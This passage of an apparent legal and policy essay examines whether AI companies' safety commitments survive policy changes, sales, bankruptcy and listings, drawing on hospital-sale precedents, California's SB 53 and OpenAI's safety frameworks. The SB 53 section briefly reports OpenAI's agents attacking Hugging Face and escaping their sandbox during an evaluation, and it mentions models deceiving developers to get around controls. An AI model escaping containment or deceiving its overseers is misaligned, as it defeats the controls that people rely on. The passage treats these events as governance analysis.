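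Chris Painter of the evaluator METR told Time that the change suggested methods for assessing and reducing risk were not keeping up with the models' capabilities. He worried that without firm thresholds, danger could increase gradually without anyone raising an alarm. Mowshowitz found the same attitude in Anthropic's listing documents that autumn. The company was willing to let evaluators work inside it, but treated slowing down as a step the whole industry would have to take together. Mowshowitz thought Anthropic was playing down both the danger of AI and its own willingness to pay for safety.

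Anthropic's argument about competitors is serious, and a company that stops alone may achieve very little. But Anthropic had competitors in 2023 too. The promise impressed people because it would be hard to keep, and Anthropic presumably gained from it when recruiting staff who cared about safety. Anthropic then withdrew the promise as it was about to become hard to keep, which is what an enforceable commitment is meant to prevent, even if Anthropic was right on the merits.

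Under the policy's rules, the board approved changes after consulting the trust, which had no veto. The trust's directors also lacked a majority at the time. The trust had just gained the right to elect four directors, but Narasimhan did not join until April. If the trustees objected to the change, they could have threatened to replace their own directors. No trustee is known to have objected in public, and they may have agreed with the change.

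Almost nobody else could have gone to court:

- Members of the public could not sue, because the directors of a public benefit corporation owe them no duty.
- No attorney general could claim that Anthropic had diverted charitable property, because the company had none.
- Shareholders needed 2% of a private company. They would then have had to show that no sensible person could have approved the change, and Anthropic's reasons were easily good enough to defeat that claim.
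- People who bought shares in November came too late for a derivative suit, although they could read about the change before they bought.

OpenAI could also have rewritten its safety framework without permission from California or Delaware. But its charity's directors would have had to answer to both states' attorneys general, and California's could have asked about the change at a scheduled meeting. Anthropic did not face even these weak constraints.

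Anthropic could have made its promise to pause harder to withdraw by putting it in its certificate of incorporation, as OpenAI later did with its rule that only the mission counts in safety decisions. The board would then have needed a shareholder vote and a public filing in Delaware to remove the promise. In 2023 Anthropic put the trust's voting rights in its certificate but left the promise in a policy that the board could change.

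## Whether commitments survive a sale, a stock market listing or bankruptcy

A company's board cannot easily change a promise in its certificate of incorporation, but the promise may not survive a sale or bankruptcy. A buyer can take over the whole company or only the parts it wants, and a bankruptcy judge can approve the sale of those parts to pay creditors. No leading AI company's safety commitments have yet been tested in this way. The closest precedent is American charities' sale of hospitals to businesses over several decades, often under conditions set by a state attorney general.

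### What each kind of deal does to a promise

A company is a legal person separate from its shareholders, so its promises bind the company rather than them. The effect of a deal on those promises depends mainly on whether the company still exists afterward and still owns anything.

| Event | Who owes the promise afterward | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Sale of shares | The same company, under new owners | The new owners choose directors who care less about it |
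| Stock market listing | The same company, with more shareholders | Investors press the directors for profit |
| Merger | The surviving company, which takes on the duties of both | The merger terms cancel special shares or replace the certificate |
| Sale of assets | The seller, unless the buyer agrees to take the promise on | The seller has nothing left to perform it with |
| Bankruptcy | The company, until it dissolves or a court releases it | A promise to do something turns into a claim for money |

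American courts generally don't hold a buyer of assets to the seller's obligations, but they make some exceptions, such as when the deal was really a merger, the buyer is just the old company under a new name, or the parties meant to cheat creditors. A company that paid a fair price for a rival's AI models and ran them itself would probably fall under none of these exceptions.

Some duties stay with property when it is sold. Someone who buys a house usually takes it subject to any recorded restriction on the land. Property in a charitable trust works a little like this, because a buyer who knows that a sale breaches the trust may have to give the property back. But if the charity was entitled to sell and received a fair price, the buyer gets the property free of the trust, and the charity holds the money in trust instead. Courts rarely let other restrictions on movable goods bind later owners,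 and there is no public register where a company could record a safety restriction on a model.

The simplest solution is for the buyer itself to make the promise, as a for-profit company did when it bought Mission Health in North Carolina.

### HCA's promises to Mission Health

In 2018 Mission Health, a nonprofit that ran six hospitals in western North Carolina, agreed to sell them to HCA Healthcare, a large for-profit chain, for about $1.5 billion. State law requires a charity to notify the attorney general before selling most of its property, so Attorney General Josh Stein reviewed the deal. According to the North Carolina Department of Justice's *Timeline of Attorney General Josh Stein’s Oversight of HCA Healthcare* (2023), HCA had to accept more commitments and give Stein a right to enforce them before he would agree not to object.

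HCA promised that for ten years it would "not discontinue the provision of" a list of services at Mission Hospital in Asheville, including emergency, trauma and cancer care. Dogwood Health Trust, a nonprofit foundation, could sue if HCA broke the promise. If Dogwood did nothing within 40 days of a notice from the attorney general, he could sue on its behalf.

This arrangement was in some ways stronger than the California MOU. The HCA company that bought the hospitals signed the agreement, whereas OpenAI's PBC signed nothing with California. North Carolina also had an independent monitor. The North Carolina Department of Justice's *Attorney General Josh Stein Works for Quality Health Care* describes how the state settled an earlier likely breach, over a closed operating room, without going to court.

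The larger dispute went to court in December 2023, when Stein sued HCA over emergency and cancer care and asked for services to return to their level before the sale. By then, the North Carolina Department of Justice had received more than 500 complaints about HCA. HCA answered that the agreement was "silent as to the quantity or quality of services required," as Jones reported in *HCA, Responding to Stein Lawsuit, Says it Never Committed to Quality Care*. HCA argued that it would break the promise only if it eliminated a listed service. The state argued that HCA had to keep the services at their old level, and that a service could become so poor that HCA had in effect discontinued it.

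The N.C. Business Court's *Order and Opinion on Cross-Motions for Summary Judgment and Motion to Exclude*, issued by Judge Julianna Earp on 27 July 2026, describes how Mission and HCA agreed on the list of services. Ronald Paulus, Mission's chief executive, wanted the listed services to be examples of a general duty to keep the hospital as it was. HCA refused, and Paulus gave in. He called the concession "incredibly painful" and wrote that he was trusting HCA to continue obvious services that weren't listed. The state cites these emails to show that everyone expected the hospital to carry on much as before, while HCA cites them to show that Mission asked for a broader promise and didn't get it. In its internal checklists, however, HCA described its duty as continuing the services "currently provided".

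Earp found both readings of "discontinue" reasonable and left the choice for trial. She did settle the meaning of "provision", holding that HCA must actually make the services available to patients. HCA had argued that a hospital supplies only the building, equipment and staff, and that independent doctors decide whether to treat anyone.

The cancer claims show how hard it is to prove that a service has stopped. Oncologists employed by Mission saw 128 new patients in December 2022 and 10 a year later, after the hospital had lost its main group of cancer doctors. HCA replied that one oncologist could still supervise first chemotherapy treatments and that the state had not identified any patient the hospital had turned away. On complex blood cancers, HCA pointed out that "hematology" had been in a draft of the list but not in the final version, and said it had treated at least four such patients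 since 2023. Earp sent both disputes to trial.

The agreement was more specific about emergency care. HCA had to keep services "generally consistent with the current Level II Trauma Program", and the American College of Surgeons publishes standards for such programs. One standard allows no more than two intensive-care patients per nurse. Two employees testified that three per nurse had become common, while HCA's chief nursing officer at the time said this happened fewer than four times a month. Earp observed that even four lapses a month might not be "generally consistent", but she left that question for trial too. She dismissed a claim about a lack of ear, nose and throat surgeons because the state had pointed to no evidence for it.

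An outside standard like this would also help with AI safety commitments. A judge can count patients per nurse, and could probably check whether a company ran a specified test before releasing a model. But one vague word, such as "generally", can undo much of the benefit.

HCA has also raised equitable estoppel, a defense that should worry any attorney general who negotiates conditions. During the 2018 review, Jennifer Harrod, a lawyer in Stein's office, wrote to colleagues that Mission's board thought HCA had agreed to keep services at current levels. "That's not what the APA says," she added, referring to the purchase agreement. HCA argues that the state accepted this reading, let the sale close and cannot now argue the opposite. Earp doubted that HCA had ever heard Harrod's view or relied on it, but she did not rule the defense out. She reasoned that the defense would not interfere with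 the state's governmental powers, because the attorney general's right to enforce the agreement came from a contract. California's rights under its MOU with OpenAI are also partly contractual. If Rob Bonta's staff wrote in 2025 that a paragraph was weaker than it looked, OpenAI might one day use that against the state.

The people most affected have had little say. Buncombe County, which runs the ambulances that serve Mission, asked to join the lawsuit. The court refused in 2024, partly because the county was not a party to the agreement (WHQR, *Buncombe County can't be part of Stein's lawsuit against HCA*, 2024).

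Earp retired on 1 August 2026, so another judge will take the case to trial. The case had no trial date when McDowell News' *Judge clears path to trial against HCA* reported her ruling. Federal inspectors found patients in "immediate jeopardy" at the hospital four times in five years, most recently in January 2026, according to a statement from the attorney general's office quoted in Kokai's *Retiring judge allows Jackson's Asheville hospital lawsuit to proceed* (2026). In October, HCA disputed the state's authority to enforce the agreement at all. State senator Julie Mayfield called this "grasping at straws", according to North Carolina Health News' *7 years after Mission deal, HCA disputes state's authority* (2026).

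The ten years end in January 2029. After that, HCA must still provide the listed services, but it may stop one if the hospital lacks the qualified staff to provide it. The state's complaint is largely about too few doctors and nurses, so the promise will become much weaker on staffing, where the state says HCA has broken it. By December 2026, the suit had taken up nearly three of the ten years, and nobody had yet established what the central promise meant.

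### The Verity Health bankruptcy

HCA at least agreed to its conditions. In California, a bankruptcy court had to decide whether conditions could bind a buyer that had not.

In 2015 Kamala Harris, then California's attorney general, approved a deal in which the hedge fund BlueMountain Capital took over six struggling nonprofit hospitals, later called Verity Health. She required the hospitals to maintain emergency, intensive and other care at specified levels, under conditions written to bind "any and all current and future owners". Verity filed for bankruptcy in August 2018, and Santa Clara County offered $235 million for two of the hospitals, O'Connor and St. Louise. Verity's bankers had approached more than 170 possible buyers, but nobody else bid.

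The county wanted the hospitals free of the conditions. Harris's successor, Xavier Becerra, insisted that they still applied, although he waived five that the county said it could not lawfully meet. Five days before the hearing, his office wrote in a filing that he "does not object to the sale". At the hearing, his lawyers said he did object to a sale without the conditions, and that they had drafted the filing badly.

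In the U.S. Bankruptcy Court's *Memorandum of Decision Overruling Objections of the California Attorney General* (2018), Judge Ernest Robles found that Becerra had given up his objection through what his office had written, and that the county and Verity had been entitled to rely on that document. Robles also explained why the county would have won even if Becerra had not given up the objection.

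Bankruptcy law lets a court sell property "free and clear" of other people's interests in it on several grounds, one of which is that the law outside bankruptcy would allow it. Robles first decided that the conditions were an interest in the hospitals because they imposed costs on whoever owned them. He then considered whether any California law made the conditions binding on the county. The statute Harris had used covers sales by nonprofits to for-profit buyers, but the county is a public body with its own duty to care for the poor. Becerra pointed to the conditions' wording about future owners. Robles answered that an attorney general's conditions "are enforceable only to the extent that they are supported by California law", and that Becerra had identified no law that extended them to this buyer.

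His reasoning is persuasive for a county hospital. The legislature wanted to prevent charitable property from losing its purpose in private hands, and this sale didn't risk that. A for-profit buyer would have been a harder case, because the attorney general could have reviewed the sale and imposed new conditions. Robles was also under pressure to approve the only offer. When he refused to pause the sale in January 2019, he wrote that a delay would probably reduce the health care available to the public, according to KFF Health News' *California Attorney General And Santa Clara County Face Off*. Judges will usually approve a sale without conditions if the hospital would otherwise close.

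Becerra appealed and complained publicly in *Bankruptcy Should Not Be Used as a Means to Evade Responsibility* (2019), but the county completed its purchase on 1 March 2019, according to *Bankrupt California hospital chain closes $235M sale* (Becker's Hospital Review).

Robles later withdrew a different ruling in the case, from 2020, which some accounts could lead readers to confuse with this one. That year Verity agreed to sell St. Francis Medical Center, near Los Angeles, to the for-profit chain Prime Healthcare for more than $350 million. Becerra set 21 conditions, and Verity challenged three of them, according to a Wall Street Journal story reposted by ABI, an association of bankruptcy professionals. Robles ruled for Verity on 12 August, and Prime and Becerra reached a compromise the next day. As part of that compromise, the U.S. Bankruptcy Court's *Order Approving Stipulation Resolving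 Debtors' Emergency Motion* (2020) canceled the ruling two days after it was issued. Prime accepted a charity-care commitment of $9.35 million a year, and the state kept its power to enforce the conditions that Verity had not challenged. The compromise did not cover the 2018 decision, which a future buyer can still cite, although it doesn't bind other judges.

Conditions also have no effect if the sale they are attached to falls through. Becerra had approved an earlier sale of four Verity hospitals, including St. Francis, in 2019. His conditions included keeping St. Vincent Medical Center in Los Angeles open for at least five years, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Conditions on sale of 4 California hospitals endanger deal*. The buyer never completed the purchase, and St. Vincent closed in January 2020.

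### Money is easier to secure than conduct

In 1993 Blue Cross of California, a nonprofit health insurer, moved most of its operations into a for-profit subsidiary, WellPoint, and sold about a fifth of WellPoint's shares to the public. It argued at first that it owed charity nothing for this. Consumer groups and the state's Department of Corporations disagreed, and in 1996 the company gave up stock that provided more than $3 billion for two new health foundations.

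Those foundations are still making grants, regardless of what the insurer does. The deal did little to control how the insurer treated its customers. In 2010, under the name Anthem Blue Cross, it proposed raising some individual premiums by as much as 39%. A regulator needs to confirm a payment only once, but must monitor a promise about conduct for as long as it lasts. OpenAI's restructuring combined the two approaches. Judging by Blue Cross and Mission, the Foundation's shares will probably last longer than its safety conditions.

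Researchers have seldom studied how often buyers of hospitals keep their promises. Joynt, Orav and Jha (2014) compared 237 American hospitals that had become for-profit with similar hospitals that had not. The converted hospitals' finances improved, and their death rates did not get worse relative to the others. This is mildly reassuring about for-profit ownership, but the comparison doesn't show whether any of the buyers had made promises or kept them. Mark Hall, a law professor at Wake Forest University, is examining the Mission sale. His preliminary report, *Mission Hospital's Decision to Sell to HCA* (2024), covers why the board chose HCA. Research on a single sale can explain how a promise failed, but it can't establish how often buyers break their promises.

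### Ben & Jerry's and DeepMind

Founders who sell a company sometimes negotiate protections without an attorney general's involvement. The ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's got unusually strong protections when Unilever bought it for $326 million in 2000. The merger agreement created an independent board and let most of its members choose their own successors. The board has primary responsibility for the company's social mission, while Unilever kept control of finances and operations and the power to appoint the chief executive.

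The arrangement was fairly peaceful for two decades. Then in 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that it would stop selling ice cream in the Israeli-occupied Palestinian territories. Unilever responded in June 2022 by selling the Israeli business to the local licensee, who continued the sales. The independent board sued in federal court in New York to block the deal. In August the judge refused to do so because the board had not shown irreparable harm, and the two sides settled in December.

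The board sued again in November 2024. It alleged that Unilever had broken the settlement by stopping Ben & Jerry's from speaking out about Gaza, and later alleged that Unilever had decided to remove the chief executive, David Stever, over his support for the social mission. Unilever denied wrongdoing. Before the court decided the case, Unilever moved its ice-cream brands into a separate company, Magnum, which listed its shares in December 2025. Magnum inherited the merger agreement, so the promise survived the change of ownership, but the dispute continued. Within days of the listing, Ben & Jerry's announced new governance rules, including a nine-year limit on directors' service that made the board's chair, Anuradha Mittal, ineligible to serve.

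Ben & Jerry's agreement with Unilever has lasted more than 25 years because it gave some people a continuing right to sue and a reason to use it. But because Unilever controlled the business, it could sell the disputed part before a court had ruled. OpenAI's Foundation can replace the directors who run the company, an important power that Ben & Jerry's board lacks.

DeepMind, the London AI laboratory, obtained much less when Google bought it in 2014. Its founders reportedly secured an ethics board and a promise that Google would not use DeepMind's technology for military purposes. Google never disclosed the board's members or decisions. DeepMind's leaders then spent years negotiating for more independence, including a legal structure like those used by nonprofits, because they thought no single company should control very powerful AI. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that Google had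 ended the talks without agreeing. Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI group in 2023, and in February 2025 Google dropped a public promise not to develop AI for weapons or surveillance.

DeepMind's founders had the most bargaining power before they sold the company to Google. Afterward, they were asking their employer for concessions it could refuse. Even if the 2014 terms were legally binding, the obvious party to enforce them was a Google subsidiary, and no outsider could read the terms.

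### SoftBank's undertakings on Arm

Britain has a system for making some of a buyer's promises binding. In 2010 the American food company Kraft bought Cadbury after saying it believed it could keep a chocolate factory near Bristol open, then confirmed within days that the factory would close. The Takeover Panel, which regulates bids for British public companies, criticized Kraft but had no good way to make it keep the factory open. Since 2015, a bidder has been able to make a binding promise about what it will do after the takeover by giving a "post-offer undertaking".

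The Panel requires an undertaking to be worded precisely, to last for a stated period and to let an outsider judge objectively whether the bidder has complied. The bidder can't make the undertaking depend on its own directors' opinion, and can rely only on exceptions that it spelled out at the start. It reports its progress to the Panel, which can require it to appoint an independent supervisor and can ask a court to order compliance. A bidder can instead announce only an intention, but then everyone knows that it has not given an undertaking.

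SoftBank, a Japanese investment company, gave the first undertakings in 2016, when it bought the chip designer Arm for about £24 billion. It promised to keep Arm's headquarters in Cambridge and at least double its British staff within five years. Arm expanded considerably, and the Panel never had to take SoftBank to court. The undertakings ended in September 2021. Six months later Arm announced plans to cut up to 15% of its staff worldwide, mostly in Britain and the United States.

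The system worked while it applied, largely because the number of employees is easy to check. A buyer of an AI company could similarly promise to keep a safety team at a certain size for five years. An undertaking to release only safe models would be much harder to draft without making it depend on the directors' opinion. The Panel's rules also don't cover private American companies, so a buyer of OpenAI or its models would give such an undertaking only if someone with bargaining power asked for one.

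### If OpenAI lists its shares

Investors widely expect OpenAI to list the PBC on a stock exchange. A listing by itself would not release anyone from the restructuring conditions, because the PBC would be the same company with the same certificate. The Foundation would keep its Class N stock and its power over the directors. However, the attorney general might not get the 21 days' notice that the California MOU requires for certain major changes, since selling shares to the public would not necessarily change who controls the company.

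The directors would face new pressure from a daily share price, quarterly results and many more employees with shares they could sell. The Foundation would feel this pressure too, because its grants depend on the value of its shares. As at Anthropic, anyone with $2 million in stock could sue over the balancing duty. A lawsuit over a delayed model would probably fail because of the mission-only rule in the certificate, but directors would still want to avoid being sued.

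New shares would also dilute the Foundation's stake. The Foundation would still appoint the directors, but other shareholders could more easily reach the two-thirds vote needed to remove one. While the Foundation has 26% of the votes, removing a director it supports takes about 90% of the remaining votes. If it had only 15%, that would fall to about 78%. That is still a large majority, but big investment funds often vote alike, so the Foundation should treat its ordinary shares as part of its protection for cautious directors as well as a source of money.

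### If someone buys the PBC

A buyer that acquired every ordinary share of the PBC still couldn't choose its directors. It would have to persuade the Foundation to transfer the Class N stock, and the attorneys general would have notice and time to object. The conditions cover this kind of takeover of OpenAI better than any other.

The commitments are less certain to survive a merger. The surviving company would inherit the PBC's contracts, including the one that gives the Safety and Security Committee its approval right, but the merger terms could cancel the Class N stock and replace the certificate that contains the mission-only rule. The Foundation's consent rights cover harmful amendments to the certificate, but Delaware courts have held that a right to vote on amendments does not automatically cover the same change made through a merger. Careful drafters therefore add words such as "by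 merger, consolidation or otherwise". Even without those words, the Foundation could usually stop a merger by replacing the directors who proposed it, if it acted in time.

A buyer that wanted OpenAI's models without the conditions attached to them would prefer to buy assets rather than shares. It would not be a party to the California MOU or to the committee's contract, and it would have its own certificate of incorporation. The PBC needs the Foundation's approval to sell material assets, so the Foundation could insist that the buyer sign the same commitments, but nothing requires it to. The duty to give 21 days' notice applies to a change of control of the PBC, which might include selling nearly the whole business but surely wouldn't include selling one model. The attorneys general could learn of such a sale only after it had closed. They could still sue the Foundation's directors for approving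 it, but would have trouble recovering the model from a buyer that had paid a fair price in good faith.

Bankruptcy would be the most dangerous event for the conditions, though also the least likely at present. Bankruptcy law protects charitable property by requiring sales by nonprofits to follow the state laws that govern its transfer. According to ABI's *Sale of a Nonoperating Hospital Doesn’t Require State Approval*, Robles once allowed a charity to avoid state review by closing its hospital before selling it, though the California statute he quoted in the Verity case also covers closed hospitals. The PBC is a for-profit company, so its sales would not get even this protection.

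If the PBC went bankrupt, it could ask the court for permission to abandon burdensome contracts, possibly including the one with the safety committee. The Foundation would then be left with a claim for damages that are almost impossible to calculate. Creditors are paid before shareholders, so a reorganization plan could also cancel the Class N stock. The attorneys general could continue to enforce public-safety laws during the case, but a claim based only on the MOU might not qualify. The judge would face the same pressure as Robles did, with a single bidder who wanted the models free of conditions and thousands of creditors waiting to be paid.

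### When the models and staff leave without a sale

A company can lose the people who build its models without any change to its legal structure. In March 2024 Microsoft hired Mustafa Suleyman, the chief executive of the AI company Inflection, along with most of its staff, and reportedly paid Inflection about $650 million, mainly for a license to use its models. Inflection was a public benefit corporation and one of the seven companies that had made safety promises to the White House in 2023. Its certificate of incorporation and its promises remained in place, but the people who could build advanced models now worked at Microsoft. Microsoft had made the same promises, but it is an ordinary company and took on none of Inflection's duties as a public benefit corporation.

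OpenAI came close to something similar in November 2023. When the nonprofit's board dismissed Sam Altman, Microsoft offered jobs to the entire staff, and more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to accept. If they had left, the directors would have kept full legal control of a company with almost no staff. California doesn't enforce agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor, so the Foundation could face the same threat if its safety committee halted a release that the staff badly wanted.

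A safety commitment may also fail to bind a company that licenses the model. Under the agreement Microsoft and OpenAI announced with the restructuring, Microsoft has rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032. The safety committee can order the PBC to hold back a model, but Microsoft has signed nothing with California or Delaware. If Microsoft already had a copy when the committee acted, its contract with OpenAI would determine whether it also had to hold the model back. The Foundation could reduce this risk by requiring every license of a powerful model to include the committee's right to halt the model's use. That term would bind the company holding the copy, which a promise from OpenAI about its own conduct would not do.

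## Enforcing published safety policies through statute and consumer protection law

Unlike a license or sale agreement, which binds only the companies that sign it, a statute applies to any company that fits its definitions, whoever owns it. California, New York and the European Union have passed laws that require AI developers to publish safety frameworks and follow them. States can also use existing consumer protection laws to sue companies that have misled the public about safety. None of these laws requires a charity to be involved, so they apply to Anthropic, Google and Meta as well as OpenAI.

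### What SB 53 requires

California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a strict AI safety bill, in 2024. On 29 September 2025 he signed SB 53, a milder bill that took effect on 1 January 2026. It was the first law of its kind in the country, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025).

SB 53 applies to companies that train a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, which only very large training runs do. Most of its duties apply only to those that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The act defines an affiliate as anyone who controls the company, is controlled by it, or shares a controller with it (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025). A company therefore can't avoid these duties by moving its training into a small subsidiary.

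These large developers must write a safety framework for catastrophic risks, publish it and follow it. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. A developer must review its framework every year. It must publish any material change, with a short reason for it, within 30 days, according to PolicyRisk's *California SB 53*. It must also publish a report on each new model at release.

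The duty to follow the framework turns a voluntary policy into a legal obligation. The act also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and about whether a large developer is following its framework. It exempts reasonable statements made in good faith. The act leaves most of the framework's content to the company, however. For example, the company must explain how it decides that a model is too dangerous, but it can choose the threshold. It can also change a rule first and explain the change afterward.

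If a developer breaks its framework, only the attorney general can sue for the penalty, under *Cal. Business and Professions Code § 22757.15* (Counsel Stack, 2026). The main exception is for whistleblowers, who can bring their own claims over retaliation, according to Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act*. The law firm ZwillGen explains that developers may not stop certain employees from reporting public dangers or violations of the act. This could help OpenAI's safety committee and the state hear about problems inside the company, but it protects only reports to managers and government officials, not leaks to the press.

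SB 53's requirements would survive a sale better than most contracts would. A buyer that trained very large models would have to publish and follow its own framework, but it would not have to keep the seller's. A buyer that only ran a finished model might not count as a developer under the law.

A gap in the act's reporting rules became obvious in July 2026. Developers have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, but OpenAI did not have to report its agents' attack on Hugging Face. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, the duty covers only incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running.

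The exclusion for evaluations may be narrower than that. The act also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, except in an evaluation designed to provoke that behavior. OpenAI had designed its evaluation to provoke hacking, not escape. Even so, a state lawyer would have to prove deception and a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the act, told KQED that he still thought it was strong but that more work remained.

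### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The first well-known accusation under SB 53 came about six weeks after the law took effect. In early February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that Sam Altman said was the first to reach the High level for cybersecurity in the company's Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released the model without safeguards that the framework required at that level (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

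These safeguards protect against misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend, perhaps by deceiving them or sabotaging their research. OpenAI replied that it needed the safeguards only for a model that combined High cyber ability with "long-range autonomy", the ability to work independently for long periods. Its tests suggested that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this autonomy. The company called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and pointed out that it had explained its reading in the safety report released with the model.

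The Midas Project seems to have the better reading. OpenAI's framework lists the risks of each level in one column and the required safeguards in another. The phrase "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy appears in the risks column. The safeguards column requires protection against misalignment for "large-scale internal deployment" and doesn't mention autonomy. OpenAI could argue that a safeguard should apply only where the risk behind it exists. But OpenAI admitted having no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on indirect tests, so even on its own reading it could not be sure that the model was exempt.

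The dispute resembles the one over HCA's promise not to "discontinue" hospital services, except that here the company wrote the rule alone. Courts often read an ambiguous contract against the party that drafted it, but they also tend to give a narrow reading to laws that impose penalties, so it's hard to predict how a judge would treat an ambiguous framework. The act's good-faith exception covers only statements, so good faith would help OpenAI more against a claim that it had misled the public than against a claim that it had failed to follow its framework.

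The Midas Project could not take the matter to court itself. The attorney general's office told Nolan it was committed to enforcing the law but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. Tyler Johnston, the group's founder, thought a violation would be especially embarrassing because the act requires so little. He said a company can "adopt a voluntary safety plan" of its choice and change it as needed, as long as it doesn't violate the plan or lie about it.

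### OpenAI's two frameworks

OpenAI published its official SB 53 framework, the Frontier Governance Framework, on 28 May 2026. OpenAI said at the time that its older Preparedness Framework was still "the foundation" of how it manages the most serious risks. But SB 53 penalizes a company for breaking "its own frontier AI framework", and OpenAI could now argue that this phrase covers only the new document.

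The table compares the April 2025 Preparedness Framework with OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*.

| | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Size of harm | Thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident |
| Risks | Biology and chemistry; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement | Cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; loss of control |
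| Models | Released models, important internal agents and some models in development | Released models and, "in some cases", internal ones |
| Most dangerous level | Halt development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | Don't release the model unless safeguards make the risk acceptable |
| Outside testing | OpenAI "will work with third-parties" if it thinks a release warrants this and it is feasible | OpenAI "may solicit" outside input |
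| A rival releases a dangerous model with weaker safeguards | OpenAI may relax its own safeguards, on conditions | No such provision |
| Changes | Yearly review | Yearly assessment; OpenAI presents material changes to the Safety and Security Committee and publishes them within 30 days |

Not For Private Gain called the newer document a "watered-down version" of the older one. That is fair for the parts that would burden OpenAI the most, but the newer document also covers smaller disasters and more kinds of risk, and it has no provision for relaxing safeguards when a competitor behaves badly. The documents also differ less on outside testing than the group suggested, because the older one gave OpenAI considerable discretion too.

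The most important loss is the instruction to halt development. The two documents describe the most dangerous level of cyber ability in nearly the same words but require different responses when a model reaches it. When OpenAI placed Astra at this level in September 2026, the Preparedness Framework required the company to halt development until it had specified safeguards that met a Critical standard. Not For Private Gain pointed out that OpenAI had restarted its largest training run on 28 August without updating the framework, and argued that the company was improvising its safeguards. OpenAI could answer that, under the framework, it had to specify its safeguards but not publish them.

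If OpenAI broke that rule, the attorney general would have trouble using SB 53 against it. The closest passage in the Frontier Governance Framework allows "continued development" of a model when the remaining risk is acceptable. A state lawyer could argue that this implies development must stop when the risk is unacceptable, but OpenAI did not write that down.

OpenAI reasonably explains that it has two documents because it wants to use the Preparedness Framework to advance the science of managing risk, with definitions that don't depend on the law's computing thresholds. A company with only one framework might also respond to SB 53 by deleting its most ambitious promises, which would be worse. But the legislature meant to make companies follow their published safety plans, and OpenAI has kept its most demanding rules in a document it can argue that duty does not cover.

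OpenAI's older Preparedness Framework still has some legal force because SB 53's ban on misleading statements isn't limited to statements about the official framework. OpenAI would risk violating the ban if it told the public that it was following the Preparedness Framework when it wasn't.

The new document is also more useful to the state than the California MOU in one respect. OpenAI names its operating company, OpenAI OpCo LLC, as responsible for complying with SB 53, so the state would not have to go through the Foundation to reach the people who build the models.

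### What a violation costs

The maximum penalty under SB 53 is $1 million per violation, and the amount depends on how serious the violation is. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, wrote in January 2026 that the company's annualized revenue had passed $20 billion in 2025. At that rate it took in:

$20 billion ÷ 8,760 hours in a year ≈ $2.3 million an hour

OpenAI could therefore pay the maximum penalty with about 26 minutes of revenue. A hundred such penalties would total $100 million, less than two days' revenue. For a company just at the $500 million threshold, one maximum penalty would equal about 17.5 hours of revenue.

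A penalty of this size would not persuade a company to delay an important model. A public finding that OpenAI had broken its own safety rules could cost it more, since business customers and investors would notice. But the attorney general would have to bring a case first, and has little reason to spend years on a lawsuit that might yield $1 million. The act also does not provide for an order to withdraw a model, although the state could probably seek one under its unfair competition law.

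### New York, Europe and federal law

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators to bring it close to California's SB 53. The changes removed a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The amended act is stricter than SB 53 on reporting, requiring developers to report a safety incident within 72 hours of learning of it. It allows penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and takes effect on 1 January 2027.

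The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is formally voluntary, but signing it gives a company a recognized way to show that it complies with the EU's binding AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code in 2025, and Meta refused. Signatories must write a safety framework and report on their most capable models. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework is the public summary of its European framework, so European regulators can see more than the public can.

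Europe can also impose much larger fines. Under the AI Act's timetable, the European Commission gained the power on 2 August 2026 to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, the maximum would be $600 million, or 600 times the Californian penalty for one violation.

Federal action threatens the American state laws. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. Congress can override a state statute, though an executive order can't repeal one. In early June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan had a bipartisan draft bill, the Great American AI Act, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*.

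OpenAI released its own proposal that week, *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026), which favored a national framework based on state laws, including SB 53, the RAISE Act and an Illinois bill. OpenAI still called for "harmonized frameworks" on transparency and accountability in a later paper, *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*.

A federal law could copy SB 53 almost word for word and still weaken enforcement. If only a federal agency could enforce it, California's attorney general would lose the right to sue a company for violating its safety framework, and enforcement would depend on each president's interest in AI safety. But a federal law would also protect people in states that have passed no such law. Its overall effect would depend largely on whether Congress let state officials enforce both the federal rules and their own consumer protection laws.

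### False safety claims as a deceptive practice

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces federal consumer protection law, has long treated a company's published policy as a promise to its customers. In 2014, Snapchat settled FTC charges that it had told users their messages would disappear, even though recipients could easily save them. The charges were based on Snapchat's own claims, since no statute required it to offer disappearing messages.

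The same reasoning could apply to a safety framework. If an AI company tells customers that it tests every model in a secure environment and it doesn't, the FTC could call the statement deceptive. The FTC would find it harder to bring a case over a sincere plan that a company later abandoned, such as Anthropic's promise to pause, because a statement of intention is usually false only if the speaker didn't mean it at the time. Private citizens can't sue under the FTC's main statute.

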